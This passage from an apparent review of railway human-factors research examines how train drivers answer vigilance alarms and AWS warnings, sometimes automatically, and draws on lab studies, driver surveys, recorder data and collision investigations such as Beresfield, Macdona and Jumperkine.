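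The drivers also had little opportunity to become habituated. They pressed the alerter button an average of 36 times each in the analysed inbound runs. They heard about 20 unfamiliar tones in a session, including the laptop reminders, or roughly one for every two button presses. The researchers acknowledge that the extra tones may have prevented habituation. Drivers with years of experience may also have been habituated before they arrived.

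The conditions were also unusually stimulating. The drivers did not know the route, and most of them normally worked under different operating rules. They were on camera, and strangers were watching them. Five of the nine reported no fatigue, and two of those five felt more attentive than usual. Ozdemir and colleagues believe that most of the drivers were more alert than they would be at work, and recommend repeating the test on real locomotives over the drivers' normal routes.

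Another problem is that the alerter began with a silent five-second countdown on the display, and the alarm sounded only if the driver had not responded by the end of it. The average response time was 3.66 seconds, so drivers typically responded before the alarm. Although the study was about habituation to sounds, it mostly measured how quickly drivers responded to a visual display. Slow responses are also hard to interpret, because a driver watching the track will notice the countdown later than one watching the display. The more attentive driver might therefore have the worse response time.

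Ozdemir and colleagues suggest that fatigue may be a greater risk to drivers than habituation. Their evidence is the same 0.23-second difference, which is too small and uncertain to support either explanation.

The result counts against the worry that drivers stop responding to an alerter within a few hours of hearing it repeatedly. But drivers could still be responding automatically, since automatic responses would also stay fast.

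### Why simulators rarely test the event that matters

One clear EEG recording from the Marburg laboratory tests is enough to refute the claim that operating a vigilance device correctly proves continuous wakefulness. But more recordings from a silent chamber would not show how often drivers on night freight trains operate the device correctly without staying continuously awake.

A test of attention to the line would need to count missed signals, but competent drivers miss very few. Even if all 16 planned encounters with oncoming locomotives in Chicago took place as planned, 16 successes out of 16 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 17%. It would be catastrophic for a railway if its drivers failed to stop for obstructions that often.

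An adequate test would require thousands of hours of driving. Suppose, for example, that drivers miss 1% of unexpected red signals when attentive and 2% when answering alarms automatically. An experimenter would need about 2,300 red signals in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. At one red signal per 90-minute run, that is about 3,450 hours of driving per condition. Showing red signals more often would shorten the test, but drivers would come to expect them. Working railways accumulate the necessary hours without making red signals artificially common, but nobody there can randomly assign drivers to be tired or rested.

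## Surveys and recordings of drivers cancelling warnings

On a working railway, drivers encounter unexpected red signals, and an on-train recorder logs the buttons they press. British researchers have used drivers' accounts and a few of these recordings to study how drivers respond to the Automatic Warning System (AWS). Unlike a vigilance device, AWS sounds an alarm just before a signal, so drivers can look at that signal when they acknowledge the alarm.

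### From the track magnet to the brake

AWS relies on magnets between the rails, usually about 200 yards (180 metres) before a signal. Walker and Strathie (2015), in *Leading indicators of operational risk on the railway*, describe what happens when a train runs over one:

1. A receiver under the train detects the magnetic field.
2. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds briefly and the driver need do nothing.
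3. If the driver may have to slow down or stop, a steady horn sounds instead.
4. The driver presses a button to cancel the horn. A yellow and black display, the "sunflower", then remains in view as a reminder that the last warning was a horn.
5. If the driver doesn't press the button within about two seconds, the emergency brake comes on and the driver cannot cancel it.

A train at 100 mph (160 km/h) covers 180 metres in four seconds, so the horn for a red signal sounds too late for a fast train to stop, and the driver has to act on the earlier horn for the yellow signal. Pressing the button also cancels the automatic braking, so a driver who presses it and does nothing else is in more danger than one who has fainted, because the train brakes automatically if nobody presses the button.

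### One horn for several meanings

*Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, a study by McLeod, Walker and Mills for Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, explains that AWS was originally meant for semaphore signals, which have mechanical arms. Coloured lights later gave drivers three or four indications, but AWS still had only two sounds. The same horn therefore sounds for red, yellow and double yellow, an earlier caution than a single yellow.

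The railway also began to use AWS for hazards other than signals. Walker and Strathie's list of these includes all temporary speed restrictions, some permanent ones and some level crossings. The horn and the sunflower are the same in every case. Britain has about 29,000 AWS sites, and Walker and Strathie estimate that a driver at 100 mph hears 2.7 bells or horns a minute. For many of the horns, the driver only has to press the button.

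Drivers cancel every horn with the same button press, so the press tends to become automatic, as consistent responses did in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments. Understanding the horn does not become automatic in the same way, because the driver may then need to brake hard, slow a little, hold the speed or accelerate. Drivers still have to work out which, even after cancelling thousands of horns.

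The railway author A. Vaughan, whom McLeod and colleagues quote, wrote of the 1936 version that "no-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning". By 1965 another author, G. F. Allen, was warning that on busy lines with closely spaced signals, where drivers meet one yellow after another, cancelling could become a reflex and lose its full meaning. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, a companion paper by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, cites Allen's observation, which was about the railway in general and did not come from an experiment.

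### What 277 drivers reported

McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers about AWS. Of these, 155 (56%) said that they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Among the 155, 77% reported doing so one to six times, 10% monthly, 8% weekly and 3% (about five drivers) daily. About 33 drivers, or 12% of everyone surveyed, therefore reported doing it at least once a month.

These figures depend on drivers noticing and remembering that they cancelled a warning without paying attention. A driver who cancels a horn automatically and then sees the signal in time may have no reason to remember the press, so the survey may have missed most automatic cancellations. It could also have counted harmless ones, since some drivers may use "automatically" for a quick press made after they have read the signal.

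A rough calculation suggests that drivers reported only the memorable cases. If a driver hears 50 horns a shift and works 200 shifts a year, six automatic cancellations in a year would be 0.06% of the 10,000 horns heard. That is a very low rate for such a practised action, and the reported rate would be lower still for most of the drivers who reported one to six occasions, because they were presumably looking back over more than a year. The survey is good evidence that automatic cancelling is a common experience among drivers, but it doesn't reliably measure how often it happens.

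About 20% of the reasons drivers gave for it concerned AWS magnets for things other than signals, such as a speed restriction that seemed less important than the signals ahead. Others were personal factors, the number of warnings and long runs of caution signals. More than three quarters of the drivers had come across a magnet they did not expect, and 16% had been confused about what a warning meant.

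Even so, the drivers thought highly of AWS. They said that defensive driving largely made up for its limitations, and that the network would be less safe if AWS covered only signals.

Eye movements provide some independent support for the drivers' view. The companion paper by McLeod and colleagues describes a 2002 study by Merat and others, which found that for a significant proportion of signals, the driver's attention was elsewhere until the AWS sound drew it back. This contradicts witnesses at the inquiry into the 1997 Southall rail crash, who maintained that drivers would always be looking at a signal before AWS sounded. Drivers therefore sometimes depend on the alarm to make them look, which makes it more serious when they cancel it without looking.

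### Eleven recorded horns

McLeod, Walker and Mills also obtained a small sample of on-train recorder data, which included 11 horn warnings. In seven cases, the driver was pressing the cancel button before the horn began. In the other four, the driver took an average of 0.60 seconds to respond (range 0.49 to 0.89). Responses this quick show no sign of habituation.

The researchers suggest that drivers pressed early because they had seen the magnet on the track ahead. If so, an early press is better evidence of alertness than an answer to a vigilance device, because the driver must have been awake and looking out of the window. But the magnet is there whatever colour the signal is, so a driver can time the press without having read the signal. A driver who had already seen a yellow signal and expected the horn might also press early, and the recordings don't show which of these happened. The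 sample also contained one press after a bell, which a driver who had taken in the green signal would have had no reason to make.

The drivers' next actions are also hard to interpret. They braked after three of the 11 cancellations and accelerated during or after five. McLeod and colleagues consider the acceleration mostly legitimate. A train leaving a station, for example, may need to gain speed even though the next signal but one is red. An analyst therefore can't identify inattentive drivers simply by checking whether they braked after the horn. The researchers were more puzzled that no driver had started braking before the horn sounded, because they would have expected drivers who saw a caution signal early to do so fairly often.

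Eleven warnings are too few to establish a rate. Even if each were an independent observation, seven early presses out of 11 would give a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 89% for the true rate. The real uncertainty is larger because the sample is, as the researchers describe it, a snapshot of a specific day, driver, driving style and route. The sample does show that early cancelling happens, and it casts doubt on the idea that a fast response means the driver has listened to the horn and considered it.

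### Mode errors

A driver can also think about a warning and misunderstand it. In what McLeod and colleagues call a mode error, the driver correctly cancels the alarm but is mistaken about what it refers to and so fails to brake. They developed 20 scenarios, mostly from discussions with drivers, to show how this could happen.

In the first scenario, the speed limit rises to 90 mph (145 km/h), then falls again before trains can reach that speed. AWS warns of the lower limit, but trains are travelling at only about 60 mph by then, so drivers routinely cancel the horn and carry on. A signal shortly before the start of the lower limit does not usually show caution.

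One day that signal is at caution because the next one is red. The driver cancels a horn for the signal, then another for the speed restriction. The sunflower now looks the same as it does at this point on every other journey. A driver who assumes that it refers only to the restriction gets no reminder from it to brake for the red signal.

The driver in this scenario need not be sleepy and may have noticed both horns. Knowing the route makes the mistake more likely, because the sunflower has always been safe to ignore there. Across the 20 scenarios, the most common contributing factors were the driver's expectations of the route, uncertainty about what a warning referred to, a sunflower that could mean more than one thing, and warnings that required no action.

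These scenarios explain how a mode error could occur but not how often it does. McLeod and colleagues assumed that the risk rises with the number of factors present, did not model how the factors interact, and said that the method needed further validation. They cited British incident data from 1996 to 2002, in which the most common cause of a SPAD was a driver's failure to respond to a caution signal. They interpreted these failures as mode errors, but the incident category alone does not rule out that the driver cancelled the horn without thinking or was distracted immediately afterwards.

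The right remedy depends on the cause. In the first scenario, the railway could lower the 90 mph limit to a speed that trains can actually reach. This would remove the large drop in the limit and the need for the second warning, leaving less doubt about what the sunflower means. But a driver who cancels every horn automatically could still miss the yellow signal. Equipment that brakes the train even if the driver has cancelled the warning, such as Britain's later Train Protection and Warning System, can help with both kinds of error. Several accident inquiries, including the one into the Ladbroke Grove collision, have discussed the confusion that AWS's multiple meanings could cause.

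### Cancelled warnings in Brisbane and Didcot

Incident investigators can compare a recording with what the driver remembers. Brisbane's suburban trains use a similar AWS, which sounds a buzzer instead of a horn and gives the driver three seconds to respond. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Signal passed at danger involving passenger train TE43* (2025) describes a 2023 incident there.

The driver had about 25 years' experience. In heavy traffic before Fortitude Valley station, the driver cancelled 20 alarms for signals at caution or stop, and pressed the button for one of three green signals, although green signals did not require it. The train then passed a yellow signal as it left the station. The next signal was red, and the rules required the driver to slow to 20 km/h before reaching the magnet 80 metres before it. The train crossed the magnet at 50 km/h. The driver promptly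 cancelled the alarm, began braking about three seconds after it sounded, and stopped 64 metres beyond the signal, with another train 296 metres ahead.

The driver remembered seeing the red signal and braking, but not cancelling the alarm, and could not say whether they had pressed the button consciously or by reflex. The driver reported a sudden sneezing fit after leaving the station, and tested positive for COVID-19 about 12 hours later. The ATSB concluded that the sneezing had probably impaired the driver's control of the train, and that the many earlier alarms had probably influenced the driver's response to the last one.

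Earlier in the journey, the driver had generally slowed for restrictive signals while cancelling their alarms, so repeated cancelling had not stopped the driver from attending to signals. Repetition may have made the action so ingrained that the driver could still do it during a sneezing fit that disrupted everything else. But a missing memory does not prove that an action was automatic, because the shock of passing a red signal could also have affected what the driver remembered.

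The ATSB had found a similar problem after a SPAD at nearby Bowen Hills in 2018. That driver had probably mistaken a green signal on an adjacent line for their own, and the ATSB judged that cancelling the alarm was "almost certainly an automatic response". The operator, Queensland Rail, concluded that the train would probably have stopped before the signal or just past it if AWS had applied the brakes.

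Queensland Rail responded by making the alarm for restrictive signals louder and the sound for green signals quieter. ATSB's *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)* objected that the alarm still did not distinguish red from yellow, and closed the issue as only partially addressed. The ATSB raised the issue again after the 2023 incident, and its *Automatic warning system alert limitations* closed it as "not addressed", while accepting that AWS would be very difficult to redesign. The ATSB refers to the potential for "habituation", but the 2023 driver's prompt press is better described as an automatic response.

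Automatic responses and mistaken expectations can also occur together. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the driver in a 2007 SPAD at Didcot had probably expected a yellow signal to change to a less restrictive indication (RAIB, 2008). The driver had also lost focus and cancelled two AWS warnings in quick succession without checking the signal. Classifying the incident as only a mode error or only an automatic response would leave out part of this explanation.

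Investigators also need to know how drivers normally use the equipment. Pasquini, Rizzo and Save (2004), in *A methodology for the analysis of SPAD*, combined databases of past incidents with field research on Italian railways. They found that drivers' procedures, and the role of equipment in their work, sometimes differed considerably from what its designers had assumed. Drivers may not follow the sequence a designer might expect, in which they read the signal, hear the alarm and then decide to press the button.

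### Later recordings

Walker and Strathie later looked for such differences in recordings of ordinary journeys. They had data from one diesel railcar covering 107 journeys and 1,638 miles over almost six days, but they analysed AWS responses on only three journeys between Ipswich and Felixstowe, treating each as a different driver's.

| Driver | Horns cancelled | Horns missed | Presses without a horn | Bells correctly left alone |
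|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 11 |

All three drivers cancelled every horn, but only 7 of the third driver's 22 button presses were responses to a horn. The recordings showed three patterns. In the first, the driver heard the horn and then pressed the button. In the second, the driver pressed too soon after the horn to be reacting to it, and so must have anticipated it. In the third, the driver pressed several times before the horn and several times after it.

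Walker and Strathie used signal detection theory to separate how well drivers distinguished horns from other situations from how willing they were to press. They measured willingness with the formula

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) ÷ 2

The hit rate is the proportion of horns that the driver cancelled, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of other occasions on which the driver pressed. The function z converts each proportion into a position on a normal distribution. A score of zero means no bias, and a negative score means a tendency to press. The three drivers scored 0, −1.21 and −1.26. Since they all had perfect hit rates, their scores differ only because of unnecessary presses.

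The bias makes sense because missing a horn triggers an emergency brake that the driver can't cancel, while an unnecessary press has no consequence. But if a driver presses at every magnet, the presses are almost no evidence that the driver distinguished a yellow signal from a green one. Walker and Strathie suggest that railways could use the bias as an early indicator of risk, though they say larger studies would first have to establish whether it is related to incidents.

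These recordings support the earlier finding that some drivers cancel warnings in anticipation, but three journeys are too few to show how common this is across a railway. Balfe's *Human factors applications of on-train-data-recorder (OTDR) data* (2021) covered 20 journeys on one route. It found clear differences in how drivers used the power and brake levers, but researchers had not yet validated such measures as indicators of good driving. After the 2018 incident, Queensland Rail planned to review its drivers' reaction times to AWS, but the ATSB's account gives no results.

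RSSB's *West Midlands Trains* describes software that lets an operator compare recordings over long periods and across multiple trains, so larger comparisons are now practical. No large-scale study appears to have used such data to confirm how often drivers cancel AWS warnings early or automatically. A useful study would test whether the same drivers, on the same approaches to red signals, brake later when they have cancelled the preceding yellow's horn early. Counting early presses would not be enough, because a driver may press early after reading the signal correctly.

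## Collisions after drivers had answered the alarms

Recordings of ordinary journeys rarely include a missed red signal, whereas collision investigators start with one and work backwards, using the train's recorder, tests of the signals, the crew's rosters and whatever the crew can remember. They can establish that some drivers answer alarms without paying attention to the line, and sometimes why, but not how often this happens, because they study only journeys that went wrong.

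### Beresfield, 1997

On the morning of 23 October 1997, the coal train described earlier was carrying its load to the port at Newcastle, New South Wales. Its crew of two reported green signals all the way. Another coal train had stopped ahead of them at a red signal, protected from behind by a yellow signal followed by a red one. Sargeant and Hobbs took this sequence from the recorder on the leading locomotive.

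| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30:15 | The train passes the yellow signal at 45 km/h |
| 06:30:54 | Someone presses the vigilance button |
| 06:31:20 | Someone presses it again |
| 06:31:46 | The train passes the red signal at 63 km/h |
| 06:32:02 | Emergency braking begins, 308 metres past the red signal |
| 06:32:25 | The train hits the standing train at 50 km/h |

The train took 91 seconds to travel between the two signals because it was gathering speed. At a steady 63 km/h, it would have taken 80 seconds. The standing train was 678 metres beyond the red signal, and the coal train needed 579 metres to stop. The crew could therefore have avoided the collision by braking within 99 metres of the red signal, or a little under six seconds after passing it. They braked after 16 seconds, when the driver saw the train ahead. Both men jumped before the impact and suffered serious injuries.

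The two button presses were 26 seconds apart, within the device's 60-second silent interval, so the crew was pressing the button before the alarm started. Without any braking, the light would not have flashed after the second press until 06:32:20, a few seconds before the collision.

Neither man could remember what the signals had shown. Technicians tested them thoroughly and found no fault. Near the yellow signal, the coal train's driver had waved back to the driver of a passing train, which suggests that he was awake and responding to events outside the cab.

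Sargeant and Hobbs thought it unlikely that the driver was asleep. They thought he was probably in a state called Automatic Behaviour Syndrome, in which a tired person can perform familiar tasks but can't respond quickly to critical ones. But they quote a definition from Canada's Transportation Safety Board that describes this state as "essentially sleeping with our eyes open", which makes it hard to distinguish from the sleep they thought unlikely. They also cite an American study in which brain recordings showed that truck drivers kept driving in light sleep for up to 20 seconds. Twenty seconds is less than a quarter of the time between the two signals.

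The evidence of tiredness came mainly from the roster. The men were on their fifth shift after three days off, working a mix of day, afternoon and night shifts. A computer model gave them a fatigue score of 83 to 84, against a recommended maximum of 80 for high-risk work. Both men said they had felt well rested. A score slightly above the maximum makes tiredness plausible, but it can't show that either man was half asleep at a particular moment.

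A driver who was awake could also have missed the yellow signal because he wasn't expecting it. The crew had seen only green signals until then, and the track ahead would have looked empty from the yellow one. The recording is strong evidence that neither man took in the signals, but much weaker evidence that the driver was close to sleep.

### Why the observer did not intervene

The second man, the observer, was supposed to watch the track, help with signals and warn the driver of any problem. Sargeant and Hobbs found it almost inconceivable that he would have stayed silent if he had realised the driver had ignored a yellow signal. They concluded that whatever had reduced the driver's alertness had probably affected the observer too.

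This is plausible because the two men worked the same roster and sat in the same quiet, comfortable cab, where the observer had even less to do than the driver. A second person adds most protection when the two people's lapses are independent. If each then missed one signal in a thousand, both would miss the same signal about one time in a million. A shared night shift makes them more likely to lapse together.

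The crew also had no firm routine for catching a missed signal. The observer said he called out signals mainly when the train changed lines, but the driver said the observer normally called yellow and red signals. If the rules had required both men to name each signal aloud, silence at the yellow signal could have alerted either of them.

The vigilance device did not help the observer judge the driver's condition, because a driver who sat upright and pressed the button on time would have looked alert. The driver and observer had worked together for five or six years. Sargeant and Hobbs raised the possibility that each had come to rely on the other to keep watch, but found no evidence of this.

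They recommended a review of rosters, a fatigue management programme, standard procedures for crews and regular changes of partner, as in airlines. They also wanted a vigilance device that only the driver could reset and that required a specific response at random. They thought it would be better still if the device recognised yellow and red signals and braked the train unless the driver acknowledged them.

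British trains already had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounded an alarm as drivers approached a caution or stop signal, and drivers sometimes cancelled its warnings without checking the signal. Even so, an alarm at the yellow signal at Beresfield would have sounded when the crew had a signal to look at and more than two kilometres in which to stop, whereas an alarm at the red signal would have left them less than six seconds to react.

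### How crews used the button

Haworth, Regan and Larsson's team at Monash University reviewed the device using interviews and videos filmed in cabs. ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024), a report on a later accident, summarises their findings. Drivers had developed a strong habit of pressing the button before the light came on, so they did not need to look for it. The reviewers blamed the fixed interval, which let drivers always succeed by pressing in a regular rhythm.

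The review includes drivers' accounts of pressing an imaginary button in the car on the way home, or on a sleeping partner, which suggest how deeply they had learned the action. These accounts are anecdotal, but the videos also showed automatic responding, and the 26 seconds between the presses at Beresfield are consistent with the same habit. The review is better evidence of how crews normally used the device than of the Beresfield driver's state of mind.

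Randomly timed alarms would keep drivers from responding by rhythm but might not make them more attentive. The New South Wales rail safety regulator argued in 2006 that drivers respond automatically to the alarm itself, whatever the interval before it. An Australian standard instead allows at most one early press per cycle. The device then ignores further early presses until something else resets it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) knew of no experiment that had compared fixed with random intervals, or devices that accept early presses with those that don't.

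### Macdona, 2004

Shortly after 5 a.m. on 28 June 2004, a Union Pacific freight train hit the side of another freight train that was turning off the main line into a siding at Macdona, Texas. The collision punctured a tank car of chlorine, and the gas killed the Union Pacific train's conductor and two local residents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MHOTU-23 With BNSF Railway Company Train* (2006) gives the signals and the Union Pacific train's speed.

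| Signal | What the rules required | Speed of the train |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing yellow | Slow to 40 mph (64 km/h) and prepare to stop at the second signal | 22 mph (35 km/h) |
| Steady yellow | Slow to 30 mph (48 km/h) and prepare to stop at the next signal | 46 mph (74 km/h) |
| Red | Stop | 44 mph (71 km/h) |

The driver was travelling slowly enough at the flashing yellow signal, then accelerated towards the steady yellow. After passing it, he reduced the throttle slightly, sounded the horn three times and reduced the throttle again, but he never braked. A curve hid the red signal until the train was 506 feet (154 metres) away, so he had to obey the yellow to stop in time. He later said he would normally have slowed to about 10 mph there.

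The locomotive had a working alerter, whose timer restarted whenever the driver made a control input, including sounding the horn, or otherwise responded at the console. At 44 mph it gave an alarm after about 55 seconds without activity. The driver last moved the throttle 25 seconds before the collision, so the next alarm was not due until about half a minute after the impact. Unlike the drivers in the laboratory tests, he had no alarm to answer in those last moments, because his ordinary driving actions had kept restarting the timer.

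At least one of these actions was a habit. The driver testified that he always sounded the horn three times when leaving the curve at Macdona, to warn anyone near the track. A driver could do this without having read the last signal. Automatic resets work as a check on attention only if using the controls requires drivers to attend to the signals.

The NTSB concluded that the driver had probably had one or more microsleeps early in the trip and then fallen more deeply asleep as the train passed the steady yellow signal. It explained the throttle and horn use as "highly practiced, nearly reflexive" actions that needed little mental effort. The driver had spent only about an hour and a half in bed in the previous 31 hours, though he had also napped on a sofa. He had also failed to sound the horn at two road crossings and had slowed sharply for no apparent reason. The NTSB thought he might have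 slowed to get his bearings after a lapse.

The evidence of severe tiredness is much stronger here than at Beresfield. The claim of deeper sleep is less certain, because the driver remembered nothing of the trip and no camera recorded him. He sounded the horn at his usual place, which suggests some awareness of where he was. He may have roused himself briefly from light sleep, as people in the Marburg experiments did to work a pedal. But he might have behaved the same way if he was awake but too tired to process much of what he saw.

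The conductor shared responsibility for obeying the signals and was supposed to record each restrictive signal on a form, along with the driver's acknowledgement, but he recorded none. After the collision he asked the driver what had happened. The NTSB concluded that he had probably been asleep for much of the trip. He had been off duty for almost 26 hours, but he had recently been sleeping at night and was called to work at about 12:40 a.m. Tests also suggested that he had drunk alcohol the previous evening.

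The NTSB addressed fatigue rather than the alerter in its new recommendations. It asked the federal regulator to require work schedules based on sleep science and to limit how long crews waited for transport after their legal working hours ended. It asked the railroad and two unions to use the accident in fatigue training. It also listed the lack of positive train control, the American form of automatic train protection, as a contributing factor.

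A person had sounded the horn at Macdona, but in a later collision an automatic horn sequencer sounded it in a set pattern. The NTSB found that the sequencer, while active, had negated the alerter by automatically resetting it.

### Beckwith and Jumperkine, 2019

Two incidents on the same Western Australian network, four months apart, are more direct evidence of drivers answering alarms while failing to respond to signals. Both involved Pacific National freight trains hauled by the same class of locomotive, with one person in the cab.

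In August 2019, a train passed a yellow signal near Beckwith at 95 km/h and the next signal, which was red, at 104 km/h. A network controller called the driver 31 seconds later, and the driver braked. The train stopped 1,605 metres past the red signal and 895 metres short of a standing ore train. The driver said they "must have dozed off".

Pacific National's investigation, which the ATSB summarises, concluded that the driver had been asleep. Yet on that part of the journey the driver had used the button and the throttle to reset the vigilance device at least eight times after both its light and its sound had come on. The company's investigators recommended alarms at random intervals, a response that combined several actions, and equipment to detect drowsiness. By December, the company had not put in place any of the measures it had accepted.

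On 24 December, at about 2 a.m., another Pacific National train approached Jumperkine, where a grain train had stopped. The Pacific National driver had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. If the driver did nothing for 40 seconds, the locomotive's vigilance device showed a light. After ten more seconds it added a sound, and after another ten it braked the train. The driver could reset the device by answering the alarm or by using the throttle or brakes.

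The ATSB combined the locomotive's recorder with signalling data and a forward-facing camera to produce the following sequence, in which the times are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:52:54 | The driver moves the throttle to idle |
| 01:56:10 | The train passes the yellow signal at 75 km/h |
| 01:59:05 | The driver presses the vigilance button for the last time |
| 01:59:24 | The train passes the red signal at 72 km/h |
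| 01:59:33 | The driver brakes gently, just after the wheels clatter over a set of points |
| 02:00:00 | The driver applies the emergency brake as the headlights reach the grain train |
| 02:00:12 | The train hits the grain train at 41 km/h |

The driver, who was killed when grain filled the cab, had answered several alarms without slowing during the more than three minutes between the yellow and red signals. In the last six minutes before the red signal, the driver's only recorded action was pressing the button. Although the driver was controlling the train by hand, the work in those minutes was close to supervising an automatic train, because it consisted only of watching the line and answering the alarms.

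The driver had also missed a sign for a temporary 30 km/h speed limit just beyond the red signal. The driver first braked too gently to stop the train. The ATSB inferred that the noise of the points had roused the driver, who then recognised the place, remembered the speed limit and tried to slow down for it. The driver almost certainly did not know about the red signal or the stopped train.

The ATSB attributed the missed signals to fatigue. It estimated that the driver had slept for five to six hours in the previous 24, and 10.5 to 11.5 hours in the previous 48. These estimates are based on when the driver had opportunities to sleep, not on measured sleep. The driver's partner said the driver had been very tired for weeks. The ATSB found no evidence of distraction, but the cab had no camera or voice recorder that could have ruled it out.

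The ATSB also considered the driver's expectations. Trains rarely met a red light at that signal, and the long run of green signals probably led the driver to expect another. The ATSB could not determine how much this had contributed. Fatigue and expectation could easily have combined, because a tired driver would have been less likely to notice that a signal they expected to be green was yellow.

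### Whether the slower answers could have been a warning

Early in the shift, the Jumperkine driver usually answered while only the light was showing. In the 35 minutes before the train passed the red signal, most answers came after the sound had started. The Beckwith driver also waited for the sound in the minutes before passing a signal at danger. An answer one second after the light appeared reset the vigilance device just as completely as one 19 seconds later.

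The ATSB suggested that future devices could detect such a pattern automatically and prompt further intervention. The locomotive was already recording the necessary information. Well before the train reached Jumperkine, a controller could have called the driver, or the railway could have stopped the train for a rest break.

A driver who answers more slowly may still be responding automatically. The Jumperkine driver may have stopped looking towards the light but kept responding promptly and automatically to the sound. A useful monitor would therefore need to record whether the driver answered the light or the sound, as well as the total delay.

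But the driver could still drive carefully during part of those 35 minutes. About 22 minutes before the SPAD, the driver began braking correctly for a 20 km/h speed limit. Ten minutes later, the driver spoke by radio to the crew of a passing train. Slow answers may therefore have been an early sign of growing fatigue rather than proof that the driver had already stopped paying attention. This would make them more useful as a warning but harder for a railway to act on, because a driver might sound alert when called.

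False warnings are the larger uncertainty. A driver who is watching the track closely may also miss a light on the console and respond only when the alarm sounds. Neither investigation compared this pattern with a large sample of uneventful night shifts. As an invented example, suppose that drivers become dangerously tired on 50 of 10,000 night shifts, and that a monitor detects 40 of these. If it also gives a warning on 5% of the other 9,950 shifts, it will produce about 500 false warnings, and only about one warning in 13 will be correct.

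That could still be worthwhile if the response were a short radio call, but stopping a freight train each time would be much harder to justify. Drivers might also learn to avoid warnings by pressing early. The Jumperkine device accepted any number of early presses, and response time can't be measured when a driver presses before the light appears.

A monitor that times drivers' answers to alarms would not have helped at Beresfield, where the driver's last press came before any alarm. It would also have had nothing to time in the last moments at Macdona, where use of the throttle and horn kept the alerter from sounding. The slowing of responses at Jumperkine is a promising sign of fatigue when drivers answer the device, but it would miss drivers who keep resetting the timer in other ways.

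### The value of a second person

The collisions at Beresfield and Macdona show that two people can miss the same signals, but not whether two people usually miss fewer signals than one. In 2017, Pacific National compared its lone drivers with its larger crews and found no evidence that lone drivers had more incidents. The company had wrongly counted four SPADs by lone drivers as SPADs by larger crews, and the ATSB corrected the figures.

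| Operation | SPADs | Distance, million km | SPADs per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone drivers, Western Australia and South Australia | 6 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Larger crews, same states | 11 | 14.9 | 0.7 |
| Larger crews, mainland states except Queensland | 101 | 49.7 | 2.0 |

Lone drivers had six SPADs over 1.6 million kilometres. At the rate for larger crews in the same two states, they would have had about one. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference from the wider group was not. With only six events, the 95% confidence interval for the lone drivers' rate runs from about 1.4 to 8.2 per million kilometres. The rates are also not adjusted for how many yellow and red signals each group met, and Pacific National could not establish the crew size for three other SPADs. The figures support the case for a second person but don't provide a reliable estimate of the benefit.

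Interviews with Australian drivers help explain how a second person might make a difference. Some said a partner could see certain signals first or prompt them to brake. Others said a partner could be distracting, or that conflict between the two could affect safety.

How much a second person in the cab helps depends largely on what that person is doing. In a 2011 collision at Dry Creek, South Australia, a trainee with limited knowledge of the route missed a yellow signal while the supervising driver was busy with paperwork. At Hurlstone Park in Sydney in 2013, the senior of two drivers fell asleep while a drowsy trainee passed two red signals. Investigators found that the crew had been responding to the vigilance device as required.

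Automatic protection may also reduce the difference in safety between one-person and two-person crews. An American analysis found that freight operations with either crew size were almost equally safe where positive train control was fully in use. The line through Jumperkine had no such equipment, so that finding may not apply there. After the collision, Pacific National put a second person in the cab between midnight and 6 a.m. on its lone-driver routes between Perth and Kalgoorlie and between Port Augusta and Adelaide. If a lone driver's train ran late and continued past midnight, someone had to check in with the driver every 30 to 45 minutes.

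A controller outside the cab is less likely to share the driver's lapse, but may have very little time to act. At Jumperkine, the control system raised an alarm as soon as the train passed the red signal, 48 seconds before the collision. The controller began an ordinary radio call about 42 seconds after the alarm, when the driver was already applying the emergency brake. The rules did not require an immediate response or an emergency call. Arc Infrastructure, which ran the network, later made an emergency call compulsory.

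Past experience can also mislead controllers. The ATSB cites research by Stanton and Baber on the 1999 collision between two passenger trains at Ladbroke Grove, London, in which the signaller took 18 seconds to act on a SPAD alarm. In every earlier SPAD the signaller had dealt with, the train had stopped within the overlap, so the signaller at first watched, expecting this one to do the same. Stanton and Baber's model of the steps needed to notice, interpret and act on the alarm gave a similar time, about 19 seconds.

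The two control systems differed, so 18 seconds is not a fair standard for Jumperkine. But the ATSB calculated that emergency braking nine seconds after the red signal might have prevented that collision. A controller who took 18 seconds to begin a call could probably have reduced the force of the impact, but might well have been too late to prevent it.

### Sleep, inattention or misreading

Drivers also pass red signals for reasons that have little to do with alertness. At Gloucester, New South Wales, in 2008, fog cut visibility to 100–150 metres. The crew braked when they saw the yellow signal but could not stop before the red. Investigators blamed the short distance from which the crew could see the signals. At Dry Creek, investigators identified limited route knowledge and distraction, and did not consider fatigue a cause. Better signal placement or training could address these problems,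 but a drowsiness detector would not.

A review of SPADs on the Western Australian network from 2010 to 2019 found that drivers rarely missed a signal completely. Of 976 recorded SPADs, 660 resulted from problems with the infrastructure or its operation, including 535 in which a signal returned to red as a train approached. Train crews' errors accounted for 260. The driver misjudged the approach in 220 of those and completely missed the signal in 11.

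To tell inattention from misreading, investigators can check whether the driver also missed other things. A driver who mistakes a yellow signal for green should still respond normally to everything else.

| Incident | Evidence of sleep or severe tiredness | Other evidence about attention |
|---|---|---|
| Beresfield | The roster and a fatigue score slightly above the limit | The driver waved to another driver shortly before the yellow signal |
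| Macdona | About 1.5 hours in bed in 31 hours, and signs of earlier lapses | The driver did not dim the headlight for the train on the siding |
| Beckwith | The driver's own account, and late answers to the alarm | The driver did not realise that the train had passed a red signal until the controller called |
| Jumperkine | An estimated 5 to 6 hours' sleep in 24, and slower answers | The driver missed a speed limit sign as well as two signals |

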